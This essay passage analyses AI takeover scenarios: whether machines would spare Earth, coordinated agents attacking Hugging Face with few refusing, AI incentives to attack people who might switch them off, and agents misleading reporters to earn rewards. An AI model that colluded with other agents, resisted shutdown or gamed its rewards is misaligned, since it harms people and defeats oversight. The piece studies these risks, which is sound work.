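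Balance therefore fails if one system outgrows all the others, or if the machines can agree with one another more easily than with people. That might well happen if they were built alike. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, and hardly any refused to join in. Agents from rival companies that answered to different owners would probably combine less readily, though nobody has observed thousands of such agents trying to do so.

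### Would it spare the Earth?

A network that had no use for people might still leave them alone out of goodwill. Yudkowsky has argued about this with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings. They discuss an extreme case in which superintelligent machines surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture nearly all of its light, and whether the machines would leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

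The gap would be tiny. Light from the Sun spreads over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 149.6 million kilometres, and the Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. Its share of the light is

π × 6,371² ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

or about 0.45 billionths.

Yudkowsky disputes the claim that machines with a whole solar system to use wouldn't bother with the Earth. He argues that being able to spare the Earth's sunlight easily wouldn't give them a reason to do so. The Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth, about $170 billion at the time, is $77, but he won't give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight, because they would have to use it to produce something the machines valued more than what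 the machines could make with it themselves.

This is a good answer to the argument about size, which is all Yudkowsky meant it to refute, but it doesn't show that the machines would be indifferent. Arnault has given large sums to charity. People would also be asking to keep light they already have, which seems a stronger claim than a stranger's request for cash, though only to somebody who cares about such claims.

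Christiano thinks that machines might care slightly about people. He argues that people care even about creatures too weak to repay them, and he estimates that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want. This concern evolved without anyone intending it. AI systems learn from the writing of people who have it, and their training rewards them for at least appearing kind. He therefore sees no good reason to be confident that AI systems would care less than a trillionth as much about people as about everything else.

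He doesn't think this makes an AI takeover safe. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because machines that cared a little about people might still kill them in a fight for control or in pursuit of a goal that conflicted with human survival.

A trillionth would also be too little to preserve the natural world if the machines had only the Sun's energy. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a trillionth of that is 380 terawatts. This is nearly twenty times the roughly 20 terawatts people now use, but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It would power lamps, heating and indoor farms, but the natural world outside would freeze. Christiano's estimate for human beings, a millionth, would easily supply the whole planet.

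### Caring in the right way

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that most ways an AI could care slightly about people would not give them a good future. They offer some illustrations, though they expect the reality to be stranger. An AI might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us.

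They also doubt that a single benevolent preference would keep its intended effect when combined with an AI's other preferences. Many people who want to conserve nature would still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to conserve people might similarly want to change them first.

Their list shows that good treatment requires a fairly exact kind of concern. It is weaker evidence about how likely an AI is to have that concern, because developers can reject an AI that starts granting ruinous wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in training is little guide to how an AI will behave once it can reshape the world. They accept that building an AI that does what people mean may be possible in principle, but not with today's methods and while companies are racing one another. Christiano's evidence is also limited, since humans are the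 only species he can point to.

People's treatment of animals offers evidence both for and against coexistence. Protected areas now cover about 17% of the world's land, and most of the animals in them could never do anything for people in return. But the people who run a wildlife reserve also decide how many elephants it should hold, and they cull or move the rest. An AI with that sort of concern might keep people safe without giving them any say. Coexistence would require it to let people's decisions stand even when it thought it knew better.

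Competition between machines is less of a threat to an AI's slight goodwill toward people than it might seem. Suppose an AI economy would grow by 18% a year, but spending on people lowers that rate by one part in a million. An indifferent rival that started at the same size and grew at the full 18% would take about four and a half million years to become twice as large as the first economy.

Differences between machines are more dangerous. In a network with no centre, even if a thousand AI systems wished people well, one that didn't could take the land or the sunlight if the others wouldn't stop it. Stopping it might take much more than a millionth of their resources. Goodwill won't protect people if it is the wrong kind of concern, or if the systems with the right kind won't restrain the others.

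### Staying needed on purpose

People might also keep the machines dependent on them. In *Incentivized Symbiosis*, Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I (2024) propose a social contract between people and AI systems that rewards both sides for cooperating. The third author is an AI trading agent. The contract would run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can alter it. Programs called smart contracts would pay out automatically when someone met the agreed conditions. Chaffer and colleagues present the idea as a philosophical exploration and hope it will prompt research.

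A smart contract can check whether a payment has arrived, but it can't check by itself whether medical advice was good. Somebody has to report the result, and an agent could earn its reward by misleading that person. Contracts that nobody can change are also dangerous when they contain mistakes. In 2016 somebody used a flaw in the code of an investment fund called The DAO to take about $50 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether. The investors could get their money back because most of the people who ran the blockchain agreed to overrule the program and rewrite the blockchain's record.

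*Incentivized Symbiosis* compares its aim to the way flowers and pollinators evolved together. But about a third of orchid species attract pollinators and give them nothing. Partnerships tend to last longer when one side can punish cheating. Soybean plants feed bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria supply nitrogen in return. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some of these roots with air that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria couldn't supply it. The plants seem to have reduced those bacteria's oxygen, and the bacteria left about half as many descendants as those in normal air.

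To have power over machines that no longer needed their labour, people would have to control something the machines couldn't get elsewhere, such as electricity, or chips that stopped working unless a person renewed their licence each month. Controlling AI reproduction would also give people this power.

They would also give the machines a reason to escape. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI's incentive to attack comes from the possibility that people will switch it off. A monthly licence that one official could refuse for any reason would maintain that threat and give the official a great deal of power over everyone else. Allowing refusal only on published grounds and after a hearing would probably be less provocative, but it would also slow refusal in an emergency.

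### Paying for people who aren't needed

Laws can make companies depend on people even when the technology doesn't. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, which keeps petrol-station attendants in work although drivers could do the job themselves. The rule has lasted because it costs each driver little and stations can't easily get round it. The attendants still have little influence over the oil industry.

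A duty to keep people in important decisions would matter more but be easier to evade. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting an AI system alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or other licensed health professional must make that decision, but they may sign off with little review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

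Suppose an insurer could save $2 million a year by having its doctors sign without reading. If inspectors caught this one year in ten, the fine would have to be more than $20 million to outweigh the savings. A regulator could fine a company that much, but nobody can easily fine a large country. Governments that thought they were losing a race would therefore be the most likely to break an international rule, along with companies that could move to those governments' countries.

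People would also have to give up more as the machines improved. Christiano gives the example of an AI that designs a particle accelerator and explains it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve a design they don't understand, or reject it and lose whatever they might have discovered. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he similarly said that if people wanted to take work back from AI, and AI was by far the most efficient way to do it, it isn't clear whom they would give the work to.

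Deliberate dependence on people fails when the gain from removing them exceeds any penalty that others can impose. It is therefore easiest to keep where speed brings little benefit and a mistake would be terrible for everyone. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country has a reason to keep that promise even if the other doesn't, because a false alarm in an automated system could destroy its owner too. An electricity trader has no such reason to wait for a person's approval, and most decisions that companies now hand to agents are more like the trader's.
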